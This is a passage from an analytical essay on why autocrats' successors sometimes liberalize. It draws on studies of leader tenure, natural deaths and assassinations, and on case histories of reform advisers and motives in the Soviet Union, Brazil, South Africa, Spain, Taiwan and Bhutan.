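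Even rulers who did reform mostly did so in their first year, so selection does not explain everything. A new leader often faces rivals and may look for allies outside the regime, as Lee Teng-hui did when he met the students in 1990. Once he has put his own people in key posts, he needs outside support less. He may also become more cautious over time.

New autocrats are more active in general. Treisman's estimates imply that each extra year in office lowers the odds of a move towards democracy by about 5 per cent and the odds of a move away from it by about 11 per cent, which helps explain why some successions bring harsher rule. Rulers also become less likely to rewrite the constitution or start an international conflict the longer they stay in office. Treisman calls his evidence on these mechanisms "hardly definitive".

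A leader's generation probably matters too. Gorbachev was 22 when Stalin died, Suárez was 6 when the Spanish Civil War ended, and de Klerk was 12 when the National Party came to power. None of them had helped found the system he inherited. Treisman used a country's income when its leader was 20 as a rough measure of the leader's values. Rulers who had grown up in richer societies reformed more, if their country was still fairly rich. But age doesn't reliably predict an individual's views. Anatoly Lukyanov, who told the Politburo that Communists would not share power, was a year older than Gorbachev and had studied law at the same university.

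New leaders also carry less blame for the regime's past. Gorbachev could criticize years of stagnation without condemning his own record, but Brezhnev could not have. A leader who did not order past killings also has less to fear from future courts. A clean record is not essential, though, since Geisel had approved executions and Chiang had run the security services during the White Terror. Chiang's illness may also have given him less to fear, because he was unlikely to live long enough to lose an election or face a trial.

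### Most successions change little

Geddes, Wright and Frantz stress that a regime can survive the loss of its leader, because someone else from the ruling group often takes over. This usually happens when a dictator dies. In *When Dictators Die*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016) studied the 79 autocrats who died of natural causes in office between 1946 and 2012. They summarized their main figures for Good Authority, a political science website.

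| | After a natural death | After other exits |
|---|---|---|
| Regime intact the following year | 87% | 43% |
| Regime intact five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Coup in the year of the exit | 6% | 32% |

Even when a regime fell after a ruler's death, a new autocracy replaced it in 70 per cent of cases. These percentages imply that only about three of the 79 deaths led to democracy within a year. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz explain that the officials around a dying ruler have chosen to support him until the end. They keep their privileges if they quickly agree on a successor, and risk losing them if they fight. Regimes without a strong party or army were more likely to collapse, but only 22 per cent did.

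Revolts and coups remove leaders of regimes that are already in trouble, which partly explains the contrast between natural deaths and other exits. The table therefore does not show that a natural death makes a regime safer.

Long rule seems to make democracy less likely afterwards. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022), in *After Putin*, studied autocracies other than monarchies between 1992 and 2019. Democracy followed within a year in 24 per cent of cases where the departing leader had ruled for at least twenty years, compared with 48 per cent of other cases. For personal dictators who were also at least 65, the figure was 8 per cent. They argue that such dictators weaken the parties, officials and civic groups that a democracy would need. However, repression usually eased in the five years after a long-serving ruler left.

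*Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken 2007) uses assassination attempts to study the effects of losing a leader. Jones and Olken collected 298 attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 succeeded. Countries where people try to kill the leader differ from other countries, so they compared successful attempts with failed ones. They kept only attempts in which the attacker used the weapon, because whether the leader died then depended largely on luck. In 1939, for example, bad weather forced Hitler to travel by train, so he left a Munich beer hall early, 13 minutes before a bomb exploded.

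Jones and Olken found that a transition to democracy was 13 percentage points more likely after an autocrat's assassination than after a failed attempt. The gap was 19 points ten years later, but had mostly faded after twenty. Assassinating a democratic leader had no such effect. Failed attempts could explain part of the gap, since a ruler who survives might tighten his grip, but further tests suggested that most of it came from the deaths. However, Jones and Olken used a low threshold for democracy, counting any Polity score above zero, while Polity's own threshold is 6.

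One study found that leaders' natural deaths had much smaller effects than assassinations, and only in the most autocratic regimes. One possible reason is that assassins tend to strike during crises. Attempts were more than twice as likely in wartime, when a sudden vacancy may matter more.

These results conflict with Treisman's less than they seem to. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz ask whether the regime survived, whereas Treisman measures any movement towards democracy, and over a longer period. The Soviet regime was intact one year and five years after Brezhnev died in 1982, but it was gone within ten. Treisman also expects little change in poor countries, where many of the world's dictators have ruled. A succession usually makes a regime somewhat less repressive for a time and occasionally leads to democracy, mostly in richer countries.

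### Successors who opened and then stopped

Bashar al-Assad inherited Syria's presidency from his father in 2000, at 34, after training as an eye doctor in London. His government freed hundreds of political prisoners and tolerated discussion groups, in what Syrians called the Damascus Spring. By the autumn of 2001 it had closed most of the groups and arrested leading participants. Assad met the protests of 2011 with force, and a civil war followed. Rebels drove him from power in December 2024.

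Abiy Ahmed became prime minister of Ethiopia in 2018, freed thousands of prisoners and invited exiled opponents home. He won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2019 for making peace with Eritrea, but a year later he was fighting a civil war in the northern region of Tigray. In the June 2026 election, his Prosperity Party won 438 of 486 seats, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia* (2026). Tigray did not vote, and conflict disrupted voting in parts of Amhara and Oromia, as allAfrica's *Ethiopia's Ruling Party Wins Amid Security and Election Concerns* (2026) reports.

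Shavkat Mirziyoyev had been Uzbekistan's prime minister for 13 years when President Islam Karimov died in 2016. He released political prisoners and gave journalists more freedom. Uzbek Forum for Human Rights' *Mirziyoyev’s Crackdown on Freedom of Expression Extends to Activists Abroad* (2026) describes how he later tightened control. Corruption and criticism of the president are now effectively off-limits as subjects, and critics abroad allege that the security services let them visit relatives only if they stay silent. In June 2025 Mirziyoyev formally promoted his daughter Saida within his administration, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Dynastic Politics Take Shape in Uzbekistan* (2025). Baqozoda's *Uzbekistan's Saida Mirziyoeva Gains New Powers, Fueling Succession Questions* reports that a new law has since given her a role in the Security Council and encouraged talk of a family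 succession.

Part of a new leader's early easing may just be a return to normal. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that repression increases towards the end of a long reign, so a successor can relax it considerably without giving up control. He may also want public support against his predecessor's allies. Mirziyoyev had less need of that support after he removed Karimov's powerful security chief in early 2018.

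If Treisman is right about income, poverty helps explain why Ethiopia's opening did not last. It does not explain Syria, which is on his list of countries that passed $6,000. Syria gained only 2 points in the decade after Assad's father died. The timing of elections may also matter. Suárez held a free election 11 months after taking office and Habibie after 13, before either had time to secure his position. Assad, Abiy and Mirziyoyev either consolidated power before they faced voters or never faced a real contest.

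### How regimes screen successors, and why it fails

Rulers have good reasons not to choose a successor carefully. An heir with his own supporters could use them to take over early, and naming anyone can anger those who are passed over. Hosni Mubarak's plan for his son to succeed him helped turn parts of Egypt's elite against him before the 2011 revolution. In Zimbabwe, the army removed Robert Mugabe when he seemed to be preparing his wife to succeed him. Many autocrats therefore name nobody or pick someone too weak to threaten them, and such a successor may also be too weak to defend the regime.

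Some leaders step down early to supervise their successor. Lee Kuan Yew handed power to Goh Chok Tong in Singapore in 1990 and stayed in the cabinet. Treisman cites this as a succession that preserved the regime, even though Singapore was already rich. Nursultan Nazarbayev tried something similar in Kazakhstan in 2019, when he gave up the presidency to Kassym-Jomart Tokayev but continued to chair the Security Council. During the protests of January 2022, Tokayev forced Nazarbayev out of that post and had Nazarbayev's former intelligence chief arrested.

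Ruling parties can instead watch candidates for years in a series of posts, but ambitious people know what the party wants to see. Suppose that 10 of 100 candidates secretly favour reform and 8 of them hide it well. The party spots and rejects the other two, but 8 of the remaining 98 are still reformers. Another decade of observation will reveal little, because those eight have every reason to keep acting like loyal conservatives.

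Screening also cannot detect views that a candidate does not yet hold, as Gorbachev's colleagues discovered. A party could try to avoid such surprises by choosing dull, poorly educated loyalists, but it needs someone who can run a modern economy.

Most successors nevertheless preserve the regime, probably because they need it as much as the people who chose them do. Juan Carlos did not preserve Spain's dictatorship, since he could remain king in a democracy.

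## Advisers and intellectual circles behind reforming leaders

New leaders often listen to people whom their predecessors ignored. Advisers can tell a ruler what is wrong with the regime, draw up a plan, open contacts with the opposition, or make it safe to discuss ideas that officials have treated as disloyal. In Spain, Fernández-Miranda found a legal way to replace Franco's laws. But rulers usually pick their own advisers and may pick people who already agree with them, so an adviser who favored reform did not necessarily cause it.

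Comparing dates is a partial test of whether an adviser influenced policy. He may have done so if he held an idea before the leader did and policy later moved towards it, but probably did not if the leader held the idea first or never acted on it.

### Yakovlev's memorandum

Alexander Yakovlev spent most of his career as a Communist Party propagandist. He studied at Columbia University for a year in the 1950s, then wrote orthodox attacks on American foreign policy. After he published an article against Russian nationalism in 1972, the leadership sent him to Canada as ambassador. Gorbachev visited him there in 1983 and reportedly helped him become director of IMEMO, a Moscow research institute for international affairs (Harris 1990, *The Public Politics of Aleksandr Nikolaevich Yakovlev, 1983-1989*). By the end of 1985 Yakovlev headed the party's propaganda department.

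On 25 December 1985, Alexander Yakovlev gave Gorbachev a long memorandum on political reform. He had drafted versions earlier that year but thought himself too junior to present them (National Security Archive, 2005). In the part translated by the National Security Archive as *The Priority of Political Development* (1985), he complained that the executive overpowered the legislature. He wanted parliament to make binding decisions and hold votes of confidence, and voters to choose between at least two candidates for each seat. He also proposed making it a crime to interfere in a judge's decision, and a new law to protect privacy, property and personal freedom.

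*The Father of Perestroika* (Pipes, 2017) describes an even bolder proposal by Yakovlev to split the Communist Party into a conservative party and a reformist one, each of which would nominate candidates for an elected presidency. Pipes thought no high official had suggested anything like it since 1917. But Yakovlev still quoted Lenin throughout and wanted the party to control who could stand for parliament.

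| Yakovlev's proposal in 1985 | What happened under Gorbachev |
|---|---|
| At least two candidates for each seat | Gorbachev proposed contested elections in January 1987; voters had a choice in many districts in March 1989 |
| A working parliament | The Congress of People's Deputies opened in May 1989 |
| Openness about public affairs | Reform-minded editors ran leading weeklies by the end of 1986 |
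| Judges who serve at least ten years instead of five | Constitutional amendments introduced ten-year terms in December 1988 |
| An elected president | The Congress elected Gorbachev in March 1990 |
| Two parties formed from the Communist Party | Never tried; the Congress ended the party's monopoly in March 1990 |

Gorbachev called the memorandum "premature", according to Pipes. Almost a year later, on 1 December 1986, he told Politburo members and party secretaries that he was more convinced than ever of "acceleration", his policy of making the existing economy work faster. He admitted that reform had proved harder than expected, even inside the party. In January 1987 he proposed contested elections.

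The dates therefore mostly fit the claim that Yakovlev influenced Gorbachev. But officials had obstructed Gorbachev throughout 1986, which gave him his own reason to make them face voters. Yakovlev probably supplied a plan that Gorbachev adopted after milder methods had failed.

The evidence of Yakovlev's influence is stronger in arms control. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev refused to sign separate agreements on different kinds of weapons, and the talks failed. Around December, Yakovlev advised him to negotiate the agreements separately, and by March 1987 Gorbachev had agreed. But Andrei Sakharov had also argued for this change at a Moscow forum in February.

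Yakovlev was ahead of Gorbachev on institutions but shared his belief that socialism could be reformed. He later said he gave up that belief in January 1987, when the Central Committee resisted elections for party posts, and concluded that "the system could not be reformed. It had to be broken." His public conduct was more cautious than this recollection suggests. Harris found that Yakovlev's support for reform varied with the strength of opposition to it in the leadership. He made no public speeches between the spring of 1987 and November, so any pressure he put on Gorbachev in those months was private.

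### Chernyaev and the research institutes

Anatoly Chernyaev worked in the Central Committee's International Department before he became Gorbachev's foreign policy adviser in 1986. His diary, *Советская политика 1972-1991 гг*, gives Gorbachev much of the credit for reform. In January 1987 Chernyaev wrote that he was delighted journalists were now writing what they thought, and that Gorbachev had understood, like Lenin with his newspaper *Iskra*, that he must begin his revolution with the press.

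In *Послесловие к 1985 году*, a later afterword to his 1985 diary, Chernyaev describes how officials like him could affect policy. Soviet leaders largely made and announced policy through speeches, but many of them could not write one. The officials and outside intellectuals who wrote for them tried to slip in some common sense. Once a leader had used an unorthodox phrase, it was safer for others to repeat, as with Gorbachev's use of "pluralism".

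These advisers did not give Gorbachev an accurate forecast. Chernyaev recalls that people close to power wanted major changes in 1985, but none of them could imagine the consequences. Gorbachev hoped that a freer society would improve the Soviet system. Chernyaev attributes this hope to Gorbachev's naturally democratic temperament and admits that almost nobody around Gorbachev could then see why it was mistaken. Gorbachev also expected the party to lead the reforms, and Chernyaev thinks Gorbachev realized this error fatally late.

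The research institutes that sheltered many of the Soviet reformers dated from the 1950s and 1960s. The leadership needed specialists who understood the West, so it let institute staff read foreign publications that the censors kept from most citizens. Robert English's *Russia and the Idea of the West* (2001) draws on nearly 400 interviews to trace a "Westernizing" outlook from the years after Stalin's death to Gorbachev's closest advisers. English argues that the ideas behind Gorbachev's new foreign policy had developed inside this community long before he needed them, and rejects the view that the policy was mainly a reaction to crisis.

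English's argument helps explain why Gorbachev responded to economic trouble by seeking better relations with the West, when another leader might have tightened discipline. It explains the timing of reform less well, because the institutes had existed for some twenty years under Brezhnev and his successors without making the Soviet Union freer. The people English interviewed may also have exaggerated how early they became reformers, since by then many had reason to be proud of it.

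### Golbery and Huntington

General Golbery founded Brazil's intelligence service and ran Dow Chemical's Brazilian business before he became Geisel's strategist. He prepared for liberalization by talking to people outside the regime. On 19 February 1974, a month before Geisel took office, he met Cardinal Paulo Evaristo Arns of São Paulo. The Office of the Historian's *Telegram 1850 From the Embassy in Brazil to the Department of State* reports that Golbery told Arns to expect only a more open dialogue in the first year, but led him to hope for progress on political rights and civil liberties in the second. Geisel's circle sent similar messages to newspaper editors and politicians.

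Eleven days before that meeting, Golbery and Samuel Huntington had discussed "decompression", a controlled loosening of the regime. Many historians say Huntington played a large part in what followed. Lemos (2014), in *The Harvard Connection and the Politics of Decompression*, says he helped develop the regime's strategy for gradual change and that the government rigorously followed his prescription. Pereira (2021), in *Samuel P. Huntington, Brazilian ‘Decompression’ and Democracy*, tested this by comparing Huntington's unpublished 1973 paper with what the generals did.

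In October 1972, Huntington met José Leitão de Abreu, chief of staff to Geisel's predecessor, Emílio Médici. Leitão hoped to become president himself and thought a plan for relaxing the regime might help, so he asked Huntington for a paper on how to do it. Some in Brazil's government were therefore interested in liberalization before Geisel and Golbery took over, even though repression was then at its worst.

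In the paper, Huntington advised the generals to settle how they would choose presidents, then bring powerful interest groups into the regime, and only then restore some civil and political rights. He also advised them to build a dominant party much like the one that ruled Mexico. The governments of Geisel and Figueiredo instead eased press censorship and let Institutional Act No. 5 lapse before they reorganized the parties. They then allowed several parties rather than building a dominant one. Geisel apparently thought that a dominant party would make him look even more like a dictator.

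Pereira concludes that the generals did the opposite of what Huntington recommended. This is slightly too strong, because Geisel had already changed the election rules in ARENA's favour in 1977, before he gave up his emergency powers. But Pereira is right that Huntington's main proposal, a dominant party, never came about. The generals did follow his advice to move slowly and keep control, though they would probably have done so without it.

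The participants disagreed about Huntington's importance. Golbery called the paper "pedestrian", and Geisel said the meetings had produced nothing. Both had reason to play down a foreigner's role. In a 2002 letter, Huntington fondly recalled working with Golbery "to help Brazil on the path to democracy". But he had wanted to stabilize the regime, and in a private note he had written that decompression was neither liberalization nor democratization.

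Advice can precede a similar policy without causing it. The Brazilian political scientist Wanderley Guilherme dos Santos read Huntington's paper in 1973, disagreed with it, and wrote his own, which rejected a dominant party and put restoring rights first. Policy later moved much closer to his advice than to Huntington's. But Pereira offers no evidence that Geisel acted because of Santos, and the two men may have reached similar conclusions independently.

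### The Broederbond thinks about survival

The Afrikaner Broederbond was a secret society for Afrikaner men, and F. W. de Klerk and many other politicians and officials belonged to it. P. W. Botha preferred advice from soldiers and intelligence officers, according to The Economist's *Breeders bounce back*, and the society lost influence under him. Its chairman from 1983, the university rector Pieter de Lange, set it to work on constitutional reform.

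De Lange met Thabo Mbeki of the ANC at a conference in New York in mid-1986. *Honouring memory of Prof Pieter de Lange* (2019), a tribute from the Afrikanerbond, the Broederbond's successor, dates the meeting to 30 and 31 May. In June the Broederbond sent its branches a paper on the conditions for Afrikaner survival. According to Moodie's *Cyril's eyes lit up*, which summarizes the paper from the society's archives, it called for an end to entrenched racial rule, accepted that the head of state might not be white, and treated black participation at every level of government as essential to Afrikaner survival. Of the 1,012 branches that replied, 96 per cent approved it in principle. The most common objection was that residential areas should stay segregated.

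The paper sought to protect group rights and so did not recommend simple majority rule. In February 1987 the Broederbond brought together about 100 prominent Afrikaners, including members of parliament, businessmen and security officials. They agreed that black South Africans must share in the highest political decisions, but ruled out negotiating with the ANC because they believed the Communist Party controlled it.

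In June 1989 the National Party adopted a five-year plan that closely resembled a new Broederbond document. De Lange denied that the party had copied it, but Gerrit Viljoen, a former Broederbond chairman, presented the plan. The society had reached these ideas about three years before the party adopted them. It was not really an outside adviser, since ministers took part in its debates. Its main contribution was probably to let loyal members of the elite consider a black president without seeming like traitors.

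### The secret talks in England

The best-known contacts between Afrikaners and the ANC began in June 1986, when the ANC's president, Oliver Tambo, met British businessmen in London. Michael Young, political adviser to the chairman of the mining company Consolidated Gold Fields, asked what a company like his could do. Tambo asked him to help the ANC make contact with Afrikaners close to the government, according to Sowetan's *Secret talks that led apartheid state, Struggle stalwarts to table* (2021). The chairman, Rudolph Agnew, approved, and Young recruited two academics from Stellenbosch University, the philosopher Willie Esterhuyse and the economist Sampie Terreblanche.

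In *Thabo Mbeki and the Afrikaners, 1986-2004*, Brits (2008) counts twelve meetings between November 1987 and May 1990, most of them at Mells Park, a country house in Somerset. Mbeki led the ANC side from February 1988. The participants discussed the armed struggle, sanctions, the economy and Nelson Mandela's possible release. Neither side had authority to negotiate.

Botha at first wanted no involvement, since his policy was not to negotiate with terrorists. The South African government later decided to allow informal contact, and Niel Barnard, head of the National Intelligence Service, asked Esterhuyse to report to him. Esterhuyse briefed Barnard throughout the talks in England, while Mbeki reported to the ANC's leaders in Zambia. Most writers believe that Botha knew about the talks. Barnard was also meeting Mandela in prison. When he told Mandela about the talks, Mandela was furious because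 he suspected an attempt to divide him from the ANC's leaders abroad.

In 1989 Esterhuyse flew to London and persuaded Mbeki to speak to Barnard's agency directly, according to We the People SA's *Professor Willie Esterhuyse*. Two of its officers, Mike Louw and Maritz Spaarwater, met Mbeki and Jacob Zuma in Lucerne, Switzerland, on 12 September. They relied on a State Security Council resolution to investigate whether talks were feasible.

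De Klerk had chaired the meeting that passed the resolution, but he seems not to have understood what it allowed. In *Maritz Spaarwater on the NIS meeting with Mbeki and Zuma*, Spaarwater recalls that the new president was "livid" when they reported to him on 16 September. When Louw showed him the resolution, De Klerk calmed down at once and took up the idea. Spaarwater did not consider him an original reformer.

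It is unclear how much de Klerk already knew from his brother Willem, who attended some of the talks in England. According to Willem, de Klerk refused to read his reports and opposed the talks until late October 1989. Robert Harvey, however, writes in his history of the period that Willem was putting questions from his brother to the ANC that April. De Klerk's anger in September fits Willem's version better, although he may have been angry mainly because intelligence officers seemed to have acted without his permission.

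### Influence or selection

Gorbachev seems, in part, to have selected Yakovlev as an adviser who already shared his views, since he had helped Yakovlev's career before becoming general secretary. But he rejected Yakovlev's main proposals in 1985, so Yakovlev was not simply repeating Gorbachev's views. Gorbachev could also stop listening to him, and by November 1989 a disinformation campaign by the KGB chief, Vladimir Kryuchkov, had damaged their relationship. Chernyaev wrote to Gorbachev in Yakovlev's defence.

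South Africa allows a better comparison, because de Klerk inherited Barnard and his officers from Botha. Their agency had been reporting on the ANC to Botha for about two years, but he had not legalized the organization. De Klerk legalized it less than five months after the Lucerne report. The change of leader therefore seems to have mattered more than the advice. The advisers still made de Klerk's decision less risky, because he knew before announcing it that the ANC was willing to talk. Lieberfeld (2002), in *Evaluating the Contributions of Track-Two Diplomacy to Conflict Termination in South Africa*, likewise finds that unofficial meetings contributed directly to government decisions about negotiating.

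Similar advice had been available for much longer. In 1979, eleven years before de Klerk's speech, Esterhuyse published a book calling for a farewell to apartheid. The Mail & Guardian credits Spaarwater and Louw with a long and lonely campaign inside the intelligence service for an accommodation with the ANC. In China, Bao Tong's office for political reform had official backing but closed after the leadership turned against Zhao.

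Some advice may never have reached the ruler. Edmunds describes a secret set of reform proposals, code-named Skrik vir Niks ("afraid of nothing"), drawn up under Botha. An insider alleged that Barnard and Roelf Meyer, then a deputy minister, suppressed them because they feared Botha's anger. Both men later helped reach the settlement with the ANC, Barnard through his talks with Mandela and Meyer as de Klerk's chief negotiator.

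## Moral conviction or calculation: how to tell them apart

Advisers' papers are better evidence of what a ruler was told than of why he acted on it. Reformers usually say they acted on principle, while their opponents say the reformers had no choice. Conviction and calculation can lead to the same act. In 1990, a South African president had reason to legalize the ANC if he thought apartheid immoral, but also if he cared only about Afrikaners and expected their bargaining position to get worse.

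Conviction here means wanting freer politics, or refusing to kill for power, even when that harms one's own interests. Calculation means choosing whatever best protects one's own power, safety or group. Four questions help tell them apart, though each can be misleading.

1. **Did the belief come before the pressure?** A leader who argued for reform while the regime was secure probably did not invent the principle as an excuse. But ambitious officials often hide such views, so silence proves little.
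2. **Was a safer course available?** If so, the leader took a risk he could have avoided. What matters is which course he thought was safer at the time.
3. **Did he continue once he could see he would lose?** A calculating ruler should try to turn back, unless that has become more dangerous than losing.
4. **Did he refuse force that might have worked?** Refusing to order a hopeless crackdown may be mere prudence.

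### Gorbachev and the use of force

The Soviet Union still had several hundred thousand troops in Eastern Europe when the communist governments there fell in 1989. Savranskaya, in *The Logic of 1989*, finds no sign, even in the memoirs of Gorbachev's enemies, that anyone in the Soviet leadership discussed using them against the opposition. Gorbachev had ruled out force well before the crisis, when Eastern Europe was still fairly calm. On 3 July 1986, he gave the Politburo a practical reason rather than a moral one, saying that the methods used in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 "will not work".

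Force probably would not have served Gorbachev in 1989. In February, a Soviet research institute warned that intervention would end perestroika and destroy foreign trust without saving the East European systems. Savranskaya thinks it would probably have been political suicide for him. He later said it could have caused a catastrophe or a world war, according to The Moscow Times' *Gorbachev Says He Averted War*. These are all calculations, but they depended on what he wanted. A leader who cared less about reform and good relations with the West would have had less to lose by sending tanks, as Brezhnev did in 1968.

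Inside the Soviet Union, Gorbachev's record is more mixed.

| Crackdown | Deaths | Gorbachev's part | His response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tbilisi, April 1989 | 19 | Probably did not know beforehand | Condemned the bloodshed |
| Baku, January 1990 | At least 130 | Declared a state of emergency | Apologized in 1995 |
| Vilnius and Riga, January 1991 | Nearly 20 | Probably accepted the use of force | Denied approving it, but did not openly condemn the army |

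Kramer (2022), in *Response to Ilko-Sascha Kowalczuk's review of Der Kreml und die Wende, 1989*, gives the best account of the Tbilisi killings. Transcripts from Georgia show that the republic's leaders approved the crackdown on the evening of 8 April, at the urging of a Soviet deputy defence minister. The Politburo had advised them to wait two or three days before even arresting the organizers. Valery Boldin, a former aide who had turned against Gorbachev, wrote in his memoir that Gorbachev "knew everything". Kramer was defending a book he had co-edited, but the transcripts are better evidence than Boldin's memoir.

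Gorbachev disowned the soldiers' actions in Tbilisi, and senior officers felt betrayed. Kramer argues that other commanders then hesitated to take part in crackdowns, in case Gorbachev abandoned them too. His response therefore made force harder to use later that year.

Soviet troops entered Baku, the capital of Azerbaijan, after violence against Armenians had reportedly subsided. Global Voices' *Azerbaijan* (2009) cites Human Rights Watch's conclusion that Moscow wanted to stop supporters of independence from winning elections the next month. Azernews reports that Gorbachev later apologized for the state of emergency he had declared.

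Who ordered the assault in Vilnius, the Lithuanian capital, is still disputed. Lasas (2007), in *Bloody sunday*, concludes that Gorbachev most likely did not order anyone's death but embraced the solution that led to the killings. Four days after the assault, his adviser Chernyaev asked him "why tanks?" and whether Lithuania was worth such stakes. According to Chernyaev's diary (1991), Gorbachev answered that he could not openly disown the army after Lithuanians had humiliated soldiers and their families. He had been willing to disown it after Tbilisi. Chernyaev thought Gorbachev had sided with the hardliners against his will.

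Gorbachev did not follow the Vilnius assault with a general crackdown, but conviction is only one possible reason. *Is this the end of perestroika?* (Bergmane 2020) shows that the American reaction became harsher within a week, and Gorbachev needed Western goodwill. He seems to have been unusually reluctant to use force, but less so when the survival of the Soviet state was at stake.

Gorbachev was also reluctant to give up office. In about mid-November 1989 he told three advisers, "I have fulfilled my mission!" Chernyaev doubted in his diary that Gorbachev would want to leave (*The Diary of Anatoly S. Chernyaev*, 2010), and four months later Gorbachev took the new presidency. He resigned peacefully in December 1991, but by then he had little chance of keeping power by force.

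### De Klerk's account of his conversion

De Klerk recorded a last message that his foundation released when he died in November 2021. In it he admitted that, as a member of parliament and then as a minister, he had defended "separate development", the government's preferred name for apartheid. He said his views had changed completely since the early 1980s, "as if I had a conversion", and that this had motivated his reforms. Polity published the text in *FW de Klerk apologises without qualification for apartheid in last message* (2021).

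If de Klerk dated his change of mind correctly, it came after the Soweto uprising but before the debt crisis of 1985. Little evidence from the time supports that date, and McNamee writes in *The Passing of the Last Leader of Apartheid South Africa* that nobody expected anything new of him in 1989. He may have hidden his doubts to protect his career. He may also have remembered a gradual change as earlier and more moral than it was.

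De Klerk's other statements complicate his apology. In 1996 he told the Truth and Reconciliation Commission that he had not authorized gross violations of human rights, and he later got a court to remove a passage naming him as a perpetrator. Human Rights Watch's *South Africa's Last Apartheid President Leaves Behind Conflicted Legacy* (2021) recounts that in February 2020 he refused to accept that apartheid was a crime against humanity. His foundation defended him, then withdrew its statement and apologized. In his 2021 message, he apologized "without qualification" but did not address questions about his role in the deaths of activists. *Apartheid crimes raised after FW de Klerk death* (Burke and Jalloh, 2021) reports that Michael Lapsley, a priest who lost both hands to a letter bomb in 1990, said de Klerk never acknowledged how evil apartheid was.

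These statements are better evidence of how de Klerk judged the past than of why he acted in 1990. He could have come to think apartheid was wrong without accepting that his colleagues were criminals, and he had legal reasons not to call them that.

De Klerk's conduct is better evidence of his motives. In 1990 he could probably have released Mandela and kept the ANC illegal for some years, since the state of emergency had contained the revolt. He took the greater risk of legalizing the ANC as well, but at the time he explained this largely as a chance to negotiate on better terms. In 1993 he carried on even though he knew his party would be in a minority, but by then turning back would have risked civil war and renewed isolation. Calculation can explain most of what he did, and the evidence cannot show how much a change of conscience added.

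### What Chiang and Juan Carlos left on record

Chiang Ching-kuo's private diaries cannot settle why he lifted martial law, because they cover only 1937 to 1979. They end in the month of the Kaohsiung arrests, almost seven years before he tolerated an opposition party. Taiwan News reports that nobody knows why he stopped writing them. The Hoover Institution, which keeps copies, says that some pages are missing or damaged and that his family has withheld some passages until 2035, but those passages come from the same years.

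Chiang's diaries could still show whether he thought about democracy before the pressures of the 1980s. But a diary records how its writer saw events and is not an objective report, as the political scientist Steven Goldstein warned at a Hoover Institution event in 2019. Chiang's actions are ambiguous too. In 1986 he refused the arrests that his security chiefs wanted, but the Kuomintang was still winning elections easily. He died before reform could remove it from power, so nobody knows whether he would have continued if it had been losing.

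Juan Carlos has left a much longer account of himself in his memoir, *Reconciliation*, which came out in France in November 2025 and in Spain a month later. According to Air Mail's *Ay Caramba* (2025), he writes that "democracy did not fall from the sky" and wants young Spaniards to know about the transition. He had a reason to emphasize his part in it, since financial scandals had ruined his reputation and he was living in Abu Dhabi.

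Juan Carlos's comments about Franco are more revealing because they do his reputation no good. Ara's *Juan Carlos I defends Franco in his memoirs* (2025) quotes him as saying, "If I am king, it is thanks to him." He says he respected Franco enormously and never let anyone criticize him in his presence. On his deathbed, Franco asked him only to preserve the unity of Spain. He also suggests in the memoir that Franco expected him to bring democracy, which a historian quoted by Dawn disputes. If Juan Carlos is right, Franco made no mistake in choosing him, but this claim is hard to reconcile with the safeguards Franco built into the regime.

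Juan Carlos still admires Franco, so he probably did not dismantle the dictatorship because it disgusted him. He more likely wanted to save the monarchy, which is the motive Treisman gives. His brother-in-law, King Constantine of Greece, had sworn in a military junta in 1967, and Greeks voted to abolish the monarchy in 1974. That example gave Juan Carlos good reason to oppose the coup of February 1981, even though the plotters might have succeeded with his support. He may also have believed in democracy by then, but either motive would have led him to make the same telephone calls.

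### Bhutan: elections on the king's orders

Jigme Singye Wangchuck of Bhutan is the strongest candidate for having liberalized out of conviction, though most histories of democratization barely mention him. He became king of the small Buddhist country, which lies between India and China, in 1972. In 1998 he gave up running the government and let the National Assembly hold votes of no confidence in him. Gallenkamp (2011), in *The History of Institutional Change in the Kingdom of Bhutan*, reports that he did so despite pleas to keep his powers. He ordered work on a constitution in 2001 and toured the country to explain the draft. In December 2005 he announced that Bhutan would hold national elections in 2008 and that he would then abdicate in favour of his son. He left the throne only a year after that announcement, aged 51.

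Few Bhutanese seem to have wanted democracy. Kaul (2008) thinks it would have lost a referendum. Officials held practice elections in 2007 with four invented parties named after colours, and voters overwhelmingly chose yellow, the colour of royalty. The king told former members of his government to form the real parties, according to The Globalist's *Bhutan*. In the March 2008 election, 79.4 per cent of registered voters took part, and one party won 45 of the 47 seats with 67 per cent of the vote. Some people then asked the king to restore the old system.

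*Democratization by decree* (Turner, Chuki and Tshering, 2011) finds no pressure for democracy from the elite or the public in Bhutan. The king could have stayed in power by doing nothing. He had also been giving local committees more responsibility since 1981, which suggests that he had long wanted wider participation. The public's reluctance is less certain, because people in a deferential society may have feared that welcoming the end of royal rule would seem disloyal.

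Reform may nevertheless have made the dynasty safer. *Shifting Tides in South Asia* argues that the monarchy acted prudently under pressure from Bhutanese society and from the region. In 1975 neighbouring Sikkim lost its Buddhist monarchy and its independence when it became an Indian state. Plotters had twice tried to overthrow the king's father in the 1960s, and someone tried to kill him in 1965. Gallenkamp, who greatly admires the king, thinks he wanted to avoid a similar fate. The constitution left his son on the throne, with the right to appoint five members of the upper house.

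Nepal offered another warning, but most of it came too late to explain the decisions of Bhutan's king. openDemocracy's *Bhutan's democratic puzzle* recounts how a mass movement stripped Nepal's King Gyanendra of his absolute powers in April 2006. Nepal abolished its monarchy in May 2008. Bhutan's king had given up control of the government in 1998 and announced the elections four months before Gyanendra's defeat. That defeat may have hastened the Bhutanese king's abdication, and Nepal's Maoist rebellion, which began in 1996, could have influenced him earlier.

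His treatment of the Lhotshampas, Nepali-speaking southerners, is a more serious objection to calling him a man of democratic principle. His government tightened the citizenship law and held a census in 1988 to find illegal immigrants. About 100,000 people fled or faced eviction between 1989 and 1992, a large number for a country that had only 318,465 registered voters in 2008. According to the Morung Express, the refugees say the state drove out citizens, while the government calls them illegal immigrants. Scholars disagree about how far the government organized the violence. The king allowed an election after a large minority had gone, and many of them were still in refugee camps in 2011, according to *Countries at the Crossroads 2011* (2011). He may sincerely have wanted Bhutanese people to govern themselves, but his government took a narrow view of who was Bhutanese.

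### When each motive matters

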